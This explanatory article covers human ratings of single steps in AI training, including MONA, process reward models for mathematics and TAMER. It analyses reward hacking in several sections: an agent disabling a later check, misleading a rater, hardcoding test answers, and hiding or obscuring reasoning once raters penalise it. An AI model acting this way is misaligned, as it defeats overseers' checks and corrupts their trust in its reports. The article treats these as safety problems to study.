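# Human evaluation of single steps in multi-step AI training and oversight

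## Judging one step of a longer process

Human evaluation of single steps is a family of methods for training and overseeing AI systems. A person judges a single part of a longer piece of work, such as a line of a proof, a command that a software agent proposes to run, or the answer to a sub-question. Developers train the system on these judgments or use them to decide whether the work may continue. The older approach is to judge only the final result.

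Developers have people judge individual steps for two reasons. Often the final result provides little information, because it comes late, never comes, or is a single pass or fail after a hundred actions. In other cases the result is available but nobody should trust it, since an agent good enough to do the work may also be good enough to make the work look better than it is. Judging a step is difficult because the person often cannot foresee where it leads, and even a confident judgment may be badly wrong about the consequences.

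A step is a unit of a model's activity that ends with a reward, a response from the environment or a human judgement. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives a turn of dialogue and a single web request as natural examples. The trajectory is the whole sequence of steps. The prefix is everything up to and including the step under judgement. The rater, which some authors call the overseer, is the person who judges the step, or a model standing in for that person.

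### How later rewards reach earlier steps

Most of the systems in question learn by reinforcement learning. A program, the agent, takes an action, the environment responds, and the agent receives a reward, which OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL* describes as a number for how good or bad the current state of the world is. The agent's goal is a high return, meaning the sum of the rewards over the trajectory. Usually the sum gives later rewards less weight. The return from step t onwards is then

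G(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

up to the last step, where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now counts for 0.729. With γ at 1 it counts in full. With γ at 0 only the immediate reward counts, and training of that kind goes by the name of myopic optimisation: later rewards never reinforce an earlier step.

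The same formula also works backwards from the last step, as G(t) = r(t) + γ·G(t+1), which is how ordinary reinforcement learning credits early steps for later rewards. Suppose three steps earn rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and γ is 0.9. The last step then has a return of 1, the middle one 0.9 and the first 0.81. The algorithm therefore treats the first step as good, even though its own reward was 0.

How good depends on what the agent would have achieved anyway. Two averages are needed here. The value V(s) is the expected return from a situation s if the agent carries on as usual. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and then carries on as usual. Their difference is the advantage:

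A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Wolfe's *REINFORCE*, an explainer on training language models, describes the advantage as positive when an action does better than expected. Training makes such actions more frequent. Many algorithms don't wait for the trajectory to end, but after each step move their estimate of V towards the reward just received plus γ times the estimated value of the next situation. Over many rounds of training, a reward at the end comes to affect the estimates for earlier and earlier situations.

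None of this guarantees that credit goes to the right step. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that feedback in real problems is mostly delayed and carries little information about its causes, so luck is hard to tell from good judgement. In their toy example, the agent has two moves available in every position, but the first move alone determines whether it reaches the reward. The later moves also come before the reward but have no effect on it.

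The problem is worse for language models, because their training often uses the crudest version of the scheme. According to Wolfe, developers commonly set γ to 1 and give one reward for the whole completion. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a popular algorithm, the model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's reward is compared with those of the rest of the group. *Self-Credit* (2026) explains that when an agent works over many turns, the score from this comparison, called the advantage, applies equally to every token the agent wrote in that attempt. If all the attempts fail, their rewards don't differ and the training signal collapses. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026) notes this weakness in agents trained to search for information.

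*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that agents now run for 10 to more than 100 turns, and that in one software-engineering set-up they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If a run fails and every action is judged by that outcome, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions that follow it. Zhang counts 56 methods from January 2024 to July 2026 that try to assign credit more accurately. One of the smaller changes, in *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026), is to place the outcome reward only on the final turn and pass credit to earlier turns through the discounted return.

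Even with that repair, training still strengthens an early step because of what happened afterwards. An agent can therefore learn a plan that no person taught it. It can also learn to spoil a later measurement, because the inflated reward reinforces the step that spoiled it, just as it reinforces other steps.

### Four questions about a step

A human judgement could replace some of this backward flow, or add to it. But "judge this step" is ambiguous and could mean any of at least four questions.

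One question a rater can answer is whether a step is correct, and this requires only the work up to that point. The standard case is marking each line of a mathematical solution. In a literature review, a rater might check whether a study was a randomised trial and whether its population was similar to the reader's. A correct step can still be useless, because an agent can write true statements without getting closer to an answer.

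A rater can also be asked whether the step helps, which means predicting something close to the advantage. Q and V are both defined on the assumption that the agent continues in its usual way, so the answer depends on the agent as well as the step. For example, setting up a difficult finish is a good idea only if the agent can execute it.

A developer may instead ask whether the rater approves of a step. From here on, approval means the rater's estimate of how much a step will help later on, made without observing what it leads to. This overlaps with the question of whether the step helps, but that is a factual question that a researcher could investigate by running the agent from that point many times and recording how well it does. Approval is the rater's own judgment, and later results don't correct it. A rater who cannot see why a step would work can reasonably withhold approval, even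 if the step might well work.

Finally, a developer can show the rater what happened after the step and ask whether she is glad of it now. This requires no foresight, but the outcome she sees must be the real one. Even a real outcome may not settle what the step contributed, as Zhang proves with a small construction. In plain terms, an agent presses the left button whenever a hidden coin shows heads and the right button whenever it shows tails, and it succeeds every time. In one possible world, the right button would have failed on heads, while either button would have worked on tails, so always pressing left is better on average than always pressing right. In another, the left button would have failed on tails, while either would have worked on heads, so always pressing right is better. Both worlds produce identical records, so a rater who reads them cannot tell whether pressing left helps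 or hurts.

Only the questions about help and approval require the rater to predict what the step will lead to. A judgement based on such a prediction is a foresight rating, and one made after the rater has seen the real or simulated consequences is a hindsight rating. This distinction is easily confused with the one between process supervision, which is feedback on the individual steps of a piece of work, and outcome supervision, which is feedback on the final result only. The two distinctions differ because a rater can score a single step in hindsight, which gives the developer step-by-step feedback that still depends on outcomes.

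Ought, a research organisation that builds an AI research assistant, illustrates the choice with a business adviser. A developer could train the adviser on the returns from trades, product launches and hiring, which favours decisions that look good in hindsight. Or the developer could train it to imitate decisions that look good to a human supervisor in advance, and give the supervisor AI tools to evaluate them thoroughly. Ought prefers the second approach because questions such as the effects of a policy over several decades provide hardly any outcomes to train on. Where outcomes do exist, a capable system will eventually raise its score by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions if that is easier. People can trust things without outcome data. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it.

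Ought also concedes that training on the end result will nearly always do better on whatever metric one picks. One commenter on its post doubted the other half of the argument too, suggesting that a system with a known objective may be easier to predict than a process made of thousands of lines that people wrote. Neither point seems to rule out foresight ratings, but both suggest that the ratings have drawbacks.

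### Four first steps compared

An agent starting a task might have four possible first steps. A is a sound plan. B is a quick plan that shows some immediate results. C quietly disables a check that a later step would otherwise have to pass. D is a brilliant step that baffles anyone who reads it. Each step has an immediate reward, a later reward that the training system will record, a true later value (what the people in charge would say it was worth if they knew everything), and a forecast by a rater who sees only the prefix.

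| First step | Immediate reward | Recorded later reward | True later value | Rater's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound plan | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| B: quick plan | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| C: disables a later check | 0.2 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| D: brilliant but baffling | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

With γ at 1, the possible training signals add up like this:

| First step | Immediate reward only | Immediate plus recorded (the return) | Immediate plus forecast | Immediate plus true value |
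|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | −0.8 |
| D | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the recorded return, which is 1.2 for both C and D. If the agent begins by trying all four equally often, its average return is 1.0, so the advantages are −0.1 for A, −0.3 for B and +0.2 for each of C and D. Training therefore makes the sound plan rarer. The reward does not favour D over C, so whether the agent ends up with the brilliant step or the sabotage depends on which it happens to try more often.

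Making the agent more short-sighted helps only up to a point. If the later reward arrives one step after the immediate one, B scores higher than C and D once γ falls below about 0.29. With the immediate reward alone, B ranks first with 0.4. A does not rank first at any value of γ, because it earns the same immediate reward as C and always a smaller later one. Lowering γ far enough therefore stops the agent from choosing sabotage, but it then chooses the quick plan.

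Adding the rater's forecast to the immediate reward, which is the MONA training rule in outline, ranks A first at 0.8. A comes first even though the rater is not a good forecaster. She underrates A and B by 0.1 each and D by 0.9, and she overrates C by 1.1. Her forecast for A could fall almost to 0.4 and A would still rank above B. She does need to recognise that a sound plan is better than a quick one, and not be impressed by things she does not understand.

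However, she cannot tell C from D. Both get 0.1, and if she rated puzzling steps more generously to catch the brilliant ones, she would also rate sabotage higher. A hindsight rating based on the training system's record would not help, because C disabled the check that would have shown the difference, and both are recorded as 1.0. She would need information about the outcome that C had not affected.

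Now suppose the agent presents C so well that the forecast for it rises to 0.9. The total for C becomes 1.1, and the rule now selects C instead of A, as it would with any forecast for C above 0.6.

This example shows three errors that also occur in real experiments. First, the rater may approve a harmful step. Her 0.1 for C, the sabotage, is a mild case, since the right answer was −1.0. It does no damage only because A was available; without A and B, C would tie for first place. Second, she may reject a good step, as she does with D. Third, the agent may lead her to a false forecast. Being misled can look just like an unaided mistake, but it needs a different remedy, because an agent whose reward depends on the forecast has a reason to get better at misleading her. An unaided mistake doesn't tend to grow in this way, at least until the agent learns to exploit it during training.

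The two ways C can win correspond to Farquhar and colleagues' distinction between single-step and multi-step reward hacking. They use "reward hacking" to mean an agent earning high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward. Examples are a chatbot that tells users what they already believe and a program that passes its tests because the expected answers are written into it. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy that earns a high return only through two or more steps, all of them necessary. The quiet form of C is multi-step, because disabling the check earns only 0.2 and the rest comes when later work goes through unexamined. C with a persuasive presentation is a single-step hack on the rater, because it earns the high score immediately. Ignoring later rewards removes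 the incentive for the quiet version but not for the persuasive one.

### Move 37

Step D has a famous real example, with good documentation of what the experts thought at the time.

In March 2016, AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On the 37th move of the second game, it placed a stone where professionals would not have considered playing. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that professional commentators first took the move for a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo. Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. Lee took unusually long to reply and eventually resigned.

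These commentators knew the rules, saw the whole board and had spent their lives on such positions, but their forecast was still poor. They also had trouble judging the game as a whole. Hassabis said afterwards that AlphaGo was predicting a win with confidence from the midpoint, when the commentators could not yet tell who was ahead. If DeepMind had trained AlphaGo on the approval of professionals, it would presumably have trained it not to play Move 37. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their own method has this limitation, and they think Move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with it.

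Even in hindsight, it is unclear how much move 37 contributed to AlphaGo's win. Hassabis calls the move decisive. An Younggil, an eight-dan professional who analysed the game, called it rare and intriguing, but he also thought Lee's reply was exquisite and judged that control changed hands several times before the endgame. This is the credit assignment problem again, and one game cannot settle it.

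Giving puzzling moves the benefit of the doubt would not have helped either. When strong players almost never make a move, it is usually because the move is bad. Some improbable moves are good, though, and people find them as well as machines. Google gave the same odds, 1 in 10,000, for the move that turned the fourth game in Lee's favor.

It was safe to let AlphaGo play moves that nobody understood because winning was the actual goal and no move could interfere with the scoring. In the terms of the example, the recorded later reward and the true later value were the same number, so D was possible and C was not. Farquhar and colleagues contrast this with tasks where the reward may be wrong. In those tasks, an incomprehensible strategy that scores well could be a good one that people never discovered, or a bad one that leads to situations where the score is no longer meaningful. They see no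 general reason to expect a human rater to know which.

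## Marking each line of a mathematical solution

A reader can often check a line of mathematics against the lines above it without knowing how the solution will end, so written mathematics needs the least foresight of all the cases where people judge single steps. In Go, by contrast, professionals who could see the whole board still misjudged Move 37. Mathematics also suits researchers because a program can check the final answer, which lets them measure what marking each line adds.

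### The first comparisons

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, made the first comprehensive comparison of process and outcome supervision on a language task. Their solver, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind language model, worked through grade-school word problems one line at a time. Raters saw the problem, a reference solution and the solver's attempt, and marked the first line with a major mistake. A major mistake was a false statement, or a line after which nobody could reach the right answer "without undoing that step". Lines before the marked one counted as correct, and the marked line and all later ones as incorrect. The team collected 9,856 line labels on 1,560 solutions.

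They used these labels to train a reward model, a second language model that predicts whether a solution is correct up to a given line. They trained another reward model on outcomes, labelling every line "correct" if the final answer was right. Either model could help choose among 96 attempts at a problem or help train the solver. One training scheme treated each line as a separate episode. The solver wrote 96 candidates for the next line, a program kept the one with the highest score, and the solver learned to imitate the chosen lines. This is close to myopic optimisation, because nothing later in the solution could raise a line's score.

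A solver that learned only from whether its final answers were right missed 23.5% of the test problems, and one that learned to imitate human-written solutions missed 22.3%. Their reasoning differed more. Among solutions with the right answer, raters found a wrong line in 19.8% of those from the first solver and 11.4% of those from the second. When a reward model chose among the attempts, these figures fell to 12.4% and about 4%. The rates of wrong lines are rough because two raters often disagreed about the same solution. In one solution with the right answer but a wrong line, the solver works out that a man uses 6 face masks a day, writes that "there are 2 days in a day", and reaches the correct total of 12 masks for two days.

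Surprisingly, the reward model trained on outcomes agreed with the raters' line labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it had learned from only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognise a correct line more easily than it can check the final answer by working it out itself. They warn that feedback on answers may not teach models to check steps in other domains, as it did here. A false line in a mathematical solution usually leads to a wrong answer, whereas an assistant that manipulates its users may get better ratings for it.

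### Eight hundred thousand marks

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, ran a similar comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model based on GPT-4, harder problems and far more marking. Raters marked a line neutral if it was correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify, positive if it also made progress towards the solution, and negative otherwise. The researchers gave raters the correct final answer but no worked solution, to avoid biasing them towards one route. Before the main round of marking, raters had to match the researchers' marks on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

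In that round, raters stopped at the first line they marked negative, which kept labeling costs down and made the comparison with outcome supervision cleaner. If a solution is correct, both methods show that every line is fine. If it is wrong, both show that it contains a mistake, and process supervision adds only the location of the first one.

The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 marks on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers looked for solutions that reached a wrong answer but that their current reward model rated highly, since the model must have misjudged at least one line in each. As a result, only about 14% of the solutions end in the right answer, although about 73% of the lines are correct.

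The researchers compared whole solutions by giving each a score, which was the product of the reward model's probabilities that each line was correct. Ten lines at 0.98 each give a score of about 0.82, and thirty give about 0.55, so the method is slightly biased against long solutions. Using the lowest line probability as the score instead made almost no difference.

Given 1,860 attempts at each of 500 test problems, the reward model trained on line marks chose a solution with the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the one trained on outcomes and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so this comparison didn't isolate the effect of the kind of supervision. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large reward model replaced the human raters and only the kind of supervision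 varied. Process supervision gave better results at every dataset size. They attribute the earlier tie on grade-school problems to the small number of marks, because a little process supervision works about as well as a lot of outcome supervision and works better as marks are added.

The result is about choosing between finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues never trained the solver on the marks, so it could not learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. In one such mistake, the reward model accepted a line that counted five ways for two people to exchange balls of the same colour, when there were ten. Searching through many attempts already exploits such mistakes to some extent. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome-trained reward model became slightly worse as the number of attempts grew, because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that it scored highly. The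 reward model trained on line marks did not show this decline, but training a solver against it would be a harder test.

### Valid lines that lead nowhere

Both sets of raters judged more than correctness. A positive mark in PRM800K requires the line to make progress, and deciding whether a line must be undone requires some idea of what could follow it. The raters knew the answer or had a full solution in front of them, which made these judgments easier than they would have been with only the solution so far.

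In the first phase of Lightman and colleagues' project, raters marked several candidates for each next line of a solution. The solution then continued from a positive candidate, or from a neutral one if none were positive. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral lines that were reasonable but made little progress. After collecting about 5% of the data, the researchers abandoned this procedure and had raters mark complete solutions instead.

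Whether neutral lines counted as good or bad made surprisingly little difference. The reward model chose correctly 78.2% of the time when they counted as good and 77.4% when they counted as bad. This is probably because every candidate solution was already finished, so the useless lines had done no lasting harm. Usefulness matters much more when the marks determine what the solver writes next.

Patil, Ramesh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Dual-Track CoT*, tried that arrangement with small models. One copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model proposes a line, and another copy, which the team trained on PRM800K, scores it from 0 to 3. The scorer sees the problem and the accepted lines but not the answer. If the score is too low, the solver gets a hint and tries again. In this student project, the full system solved 36 of 50 test problems, while the same base model solved 39 by writing out its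 reasoning in one go, a difference too small to mean much. The error analysis is more useful because the team read all 50 solutions.

Some of the evaluator's errors were about correctness. It rejected valid opening lines and pushed the solver away from simple solutions, and it accepted a line in which the solver read 150% as 0.15. More often, it approved a line with correct arithmetic that answered the wrong question. In one problem, the solver subtracted one profit from another, although Patil and colleagues read the question as asking for the total. In another, the solver invented calendar years for a problem that gave only ages, and the evaluator accepted them because the sums based on them worked out. In a third, the solver repeated the same sentence for several steps, and the evaluator gave it high scores each time.

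A rater can catch the repeated sentence from the prefix alone, so that error does not come from a lack of foresight. The cause is less clear when the solver answers the wrong question. One of the 50 problems asked for the first year an investment makes a profit, and the solver gave the year it breaks even. Finding the break-even year is a good step if the next line adds a year but a mistake if the solver stops there, so the rater has to guess what comes next.

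These cases suggest that training a model on human marks doesn't guarantee that it will attend to the question as a person would. They don't show how often people make the same errors, since a small model made these and people might well notice an invented date.

### Finishing the solution from each line

If a line's usefulness depends on what comes next, a developer can estimate it without human annotators. In *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a language model called the completer starts from the line and finishes the solution several times, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. The line then gets either a soft label, which is the share of attempts that reach the right answer, or a hard label, which is 1 if any attempt does and 0 otherwise. If 3 of 8 attempts succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

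This replaces the rater's prediction with simulated outcomes. The soft label estimates the action value Q, assuming the completer writes the rest of the solution.

The researchers checked the method against 160 lines they had marked by hand. With four attempts per line and a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels matched their marks 86% of the time. More attempts made the hard labels worse, because the completer sometimes recovers from a bad line. If it recovers one time in ten, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, and with 64 attempts the bad line almost always gets a good label. Soft labels don't have this problem and came closer to the human marks as the number of attempts grew, but reward models trained on either kind performed about equally well.

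Wang and colleagues also trained solvers on the scores, which Lightman and colleagues had not done. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model improved from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on harder ones. When trained with an outcome-based reward model instead, it reached 81.8% and 31.3%. On the harder problems, a reward model trained on their automatic labels also did better than one trained on PRM800K. However, their dataset was about four times as large, and its solutions came from models like the ones they were testing, whereas PRM800K's came from GPT-4.

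A label of this kind depends on the completer that finishes the solution. A clever line gets a low label if the completer cannot continue from it, much as it would from a confused human rater. A false line can get a high label because the completer tends to correct it. The method also needs a final answer that a program can check, and an unreliable check makes every label less reliable.

*AutoPSV* (2024) describes a variant that needs less computation because it avoids most of the repeated solving. A model trained on final answers estimates, for each prefix, the chance that the solution will end correctly. If the estimate drops sharply when a line is added, the method labels that line an error. Because the label depends on the change in the estimate, it resembles the advantage more than Q.

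That difference affects training. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that if a developer rewards each step by its advantage under any policy (any way of choosing steps), the best solver under these rewards will also be the best by the original measure. They also prove that rewarding steps by Q can fail.

To see why, suppose a solver has two lines left to write. After a safe first line, it gets the right answer 90% of the time, whatever it writes next. After a harder first line, it succeeds if and only if it writes the right second line, which it currently does half the time. It chooses each first line half the time, so its overall success rate is 70%.

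| Route | Q for each line | Advantage of each line | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe line, then any second line | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 | 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Harder line, then the right second line | 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 | −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 | 1.0 |

Rewarding Q favours the safe route because it counts the same good position twice. The advantages on each route add up to its true success rate minus 0.7, so their totals rank the routes correctly. But the harder first line has an advantage of −0.2, so a solver trained on each line's own score would avoid it. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover myopic optimisation, even if every mark is exact. The developer would have to let later marks count towards earlier lines, or recompute the marks once the solver has learned the second line.

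### Whether line marks are necessary

People may not need to mark lines at all if outcomes can supply the labels. In a 2025 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Jia and colleagues prove that learning from outcomes takes no more data than learning from step rewards, up to factors that grow as a power of the number of steps.

The learner has n recorded trajectories and knows only the total reward of each. It chooses, from a set R of candidate reward functions, the one whose step rewards add up most nearly to the recorded totals. It can then use that function to estimate the expected return of a different policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of this estimate is at most a constant times

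H^(3/2) · √( C · log(|R|/δ) / n )

where H is the number of steps and |R| is the number of candidates. C measures how well the data cover the new policy. To compute it, take each situation and action, divide how often the new policy gets there and takes that action by how often the old one did, and keep the largest ratio. Halving the error takes four times as many trajectories.

A reward function that fits the totals well must also get the partial sums roughly right in every situation that appears often in the data. On a single trajectory, it could be far too high on one step and far too low on another and still match the total. But many trajectories reach the same situation by different routes, and what happens afterwards does not depend on the route. If the errors before that point differed between routes, the totals would be wrong for some of them and the fit would be poor.

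The theorem assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates, that the recorded outcome is the sum of the true step rewards, and that C is not too large. The assumption about C is awkward for language models. In a written solution, the situation is the whole text so far, so once two solutions diverge, they never reach the same situation again. Jia and colleagues note, when they discuss training on preferences, that coverage of single steps essentially becomes coverage of whole trajectories in this setting. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to write each of 30 lines, C is at least 2³⁰, or about a billion, and the theorem still holds but its guarantee is very weak.

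Even where the guarantee is strong, it doesn't establish that outcome supervision is safe, because the theorem compares two ways of learning the same reward and assumes that this reward is the right one. Outcome supervision could learn very efficiently to reward step C from the earlier example, which disables a later check. The safety case for human marks is that they can differ from what the recorded outcomes imply. A rater who sees a line about disabling a check can mark it down regardless of the outcome, but recorded outcomes can't show whether raters will do so.

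The theorem also doesn't cover cases where the reasoning itself matters. Someone who uses a model to teach children arithmetic wants the explanation to be right, but a solution that includes the phrase "2 days in a day" gets full marks when graded only on its final answer.

### Judging a line with the later lines in view

A rater could also wait until the solution is complete and then go back and judge each line. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a reward model that does this, called the Global Perspective Process Reward Model. For each line, the model receives the problem, the earlier lines with its own verdicts on them, and all the later lines. It checks whether the line fits the earlier ones, whether later lines make reasonable use of it, whether it is valid in itself, and whether it still helps answer the question.

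Later lines are included because current models often explore, backtrack and correct themselves, so a line that looks like an error at the time may be a detour that the solution needs. Without the later lines, the researchers' model found the first error correctly in 49.2% of cases, put it in the wrong place in 37.6% and missed it in 13.2%. Adding them cut the wrong placements to 15.7%, which suggests that the need for foresight was an obstacle even in mathematics.

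The overall gains are smaller than they first appear. Zhang and colleagues report improvements of 7.8 points on PRMBench and 5.4 on ProcessBench, two tests of finding errors in reasoning. Those figures match a comparison between their 14-billion-parameter model and a rival half its size. The same model leads GenPRM-7B, a stronger 7-billion-parameter rival, by 7.2 points on PRMBench but only 1.5 on ProcessBench. Their 4-billion-parameter version does better for its size, tying with GenPRM-7B at 74.3 on ProcessBench. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general model with no special training for the task, scores 87.9 on the same test.

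The same ProcessBench results offer some evidence about automatic labels. The *Math-Shepherd* reward model, which was trained on such labels, scores 31.5, while two models trained on PRM800K's human labels score 38.4 and 56.5. They have different base models, so the gap can't be attributed to the labels alone. Still, this order is what one would expect if completing a partial solution many times is better for predicting whether the solver will succeed than for locating errors in its reasoning.

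The same solver writes both the line being judged and the later lines used to judge it. If a developer trained the solver against this reward model, it could learn to write later lines that make an earlier one look justified, and the benchmarks don't test for this. Using the model to steer a solution as it unfolds also takes a lot of computation, because each candidate line needs a complete continuation before the model can judge it.

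### Marks on a model's own reasoning

The lines that raters mark in these experiments are the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced the work on PRM800K, says process supervision benefits alignment because it directly trains a model to produce reasoning "endorsed by humans". This is true of the written reasoning, but Uesato and colleagues had already cautioned that such reasoning need not represent what happens inside the network, especially in domains where a model might deceive.

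If raters mark down a line of reasoning that reveals a bad plan, the model can score better by giving up the plan or by leaving out the line. Suppose a programming agent scores 0.6 on average for an honest attempt and 1.0 for writing the expected test answers into its program. Raters subtract 1.0 when the agent explains this trick in its reasoning. The trick then scores 0 with the explanation but still scores 1.0 without it, so training favours the trick without the explanation. This leaves the developer worse off than before the marking, when a person reading the reasoning could have caught the trick.

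Instead of leaving out reasoning, a model may write it in a form that the rater cannot read. This possibility comes up again with the loan task in the MONA experiments.

This problem is fairly hard to see in mathematics, because a solver gains little by concealing a calculation and an incorrect line usually leads to a wrong answer anyway. Lightman and colleagues also avoided the problem by training only the reward model on the marks, so their good results don't show that training a solver on judgements of its reasoning is safe. Uesato and colleagues and Wang and colleagues did train solvers on such scores, but on problems where there was little to hide.

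A developer can remove the direct incentive by showing graders only the answer and the actions, not the reasoning. People can still read the reasoning to look for problems, provided that nobody turns what they find into a reward. But the reasoning then gets no line-by-line feedback. The reward for the answer and the actions shapes it instead, so the developer is again relying on outcome supervision for that part of the work, with any errors in how the outcome is measured.

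## People rating the single actions of a learning agent

Raters who mark mathematics get instructions about what counts as a good line, but people who train a robot or a game character often get just two buttons, one for good and one for bad, and press one within about a second of seeing an action. The designer then has to decide whether people mean the press as a reward to add to later rewards, a judgment of where the action leads, or a comment on whether the agent is improving. Experiments since 2009 suggest that people mostly mean something like the second or third, and that an agent designed to add up the presses as rewards may never finish its task.

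### Choosing the action with the highest predicted rating

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A trainer watches the agent and presses a key to reward or punish its latest action. The agent receives no other feedback, not even the score of the game it is playing. A model predicts how the trainer would rate each action in each situation, and each new rating corrects the model by the difference between the actual and predicted ratings. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. If the trainer presses nothing, the model doesn't change, because she may have stopped paying attention.

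The agent does not add up the ratings it expects to receive later, so its optimisation is myopic (γ = 0). Knox and Stone justify this by arguing that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects when she presses the key. She therefore does the credit assignment that ordinary reinforcement learning does by passing rewards backwards, and the algorithm only has to match each press to the right moment. In Mountain Car, where a car rocks back and forth between two hills until it can climb one, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, and the program spread each rating over the actions from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

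Nine people trained agents to play Tetris by rating their actions, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. Another method that also learned a scoring function needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines. Methods that searched directly for good strategies eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Most of the human trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

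### Why an agent that adds up ratings may never finish

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) tested what happens when an agent looks beyond the next rating, treating human ratings as ordinary rewards and maximising their sum. They noticed that all the earlier systems had discounted future ratings unusually heavily, which nobody had pointed out. One system used a seemingly far-sighted discount factor (γ = 0.99), but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a rating one second away counted only about 13% as much as an immediate one.

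The trouble starts because people tend to give more reward than punishment. In earlier experiments with Tetris and Mountain Car, 45 of 46 trainers did so overall, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines a game gave mostly reward.

Suppose an agent in a corridor stands one step from its goal. The trainer gives +1 for any step towards the goal, including the last, and −0.5 for any step away. If the agent steps back and then forward again, it receives 0.5 in total and is back where it started. If it steps to the goal instead, it receives 1 and the task ends, so it gets no more ratings.

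| γ | Step into the goal | Pace back and forth forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.11 |
| 1 | 1 | no upper limit |

The agent finishes only if γ is below about 0.82. At 0.9, the trainer could still get the agent to finish by giving a reward of 3 for reaching the goal. At 1, no bonus is large enough, because one more lap always adds 0.5 and the agent can still collect the bonus afterwards. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. A trainer could avoid it by punishing every backward step at least as much as she rewards the forward one, but she would have to do this for every possible loop.

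In their first experiment, Knox and Stone took models of 19 people's Mountain Car ratings and trained new agents to maximise the predicted ratings at different values of γ. All 19 agents ended up with the worst possible performance when γ was 1, and 18 did when it was 0.99. These failing agents collected more predicted reward than the agents that reached the top of the hill. The researchers watched five of them, and each was moving in some kind of loop.

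But the trainers had rated short-sighted agents and might have rated differently if they had seen these loops. So in a second experiment, 42 people trained agents live in a small maze, with each agent using one of five values of γ. Success still fell steadily as γ rose. Some trainers tried to adapt, and one, whose agent had a γ of 0.9, reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. Even so, 35 of the 42 sets of ratings contained at least one loop with a positive total.

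Knox and Stone (2014) later made far-sighted learning work in simple tasks by stopping the task from ending. In the corridor, the agent would return to the start after reaching the goal and keep collecting ratings. Walking to the goal repeatedly would then earn 1 per step, while pacing would earn an average of 0.25. This change reduced the problem and sometimes eliminated it. The failure comes from combining generous ratings, summing and a task that ends, so the 2012 result doesn't show that human ratings and long horizons are incompatible.

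*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a 2025 survey, reports that language models trained on mathematics often add many correct but unnecessary steps because a reward model scores them well. *Stop Summation* (2025) attributes this kind of failure to adding up the step scores. In one case, the model wrote more and more steps of general thinking and fewer steps of actual solution. When the researchers subtracted an average score from each step, the model wrote only a single step. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a remedy that values each step by the lowest score still to come instead of the sum. The scores in these experiments came from models, so human generosity can't be the direct cause, but human ratings add up in a similar way.

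### Ratings that change as the agent improves

TAMER's model assumes that the rating for a given action in a given situation stays fairly stable. Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that trainers raise their standards as the agent gets better. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this idea in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) by asking people to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal quickly without crossing some green cells.

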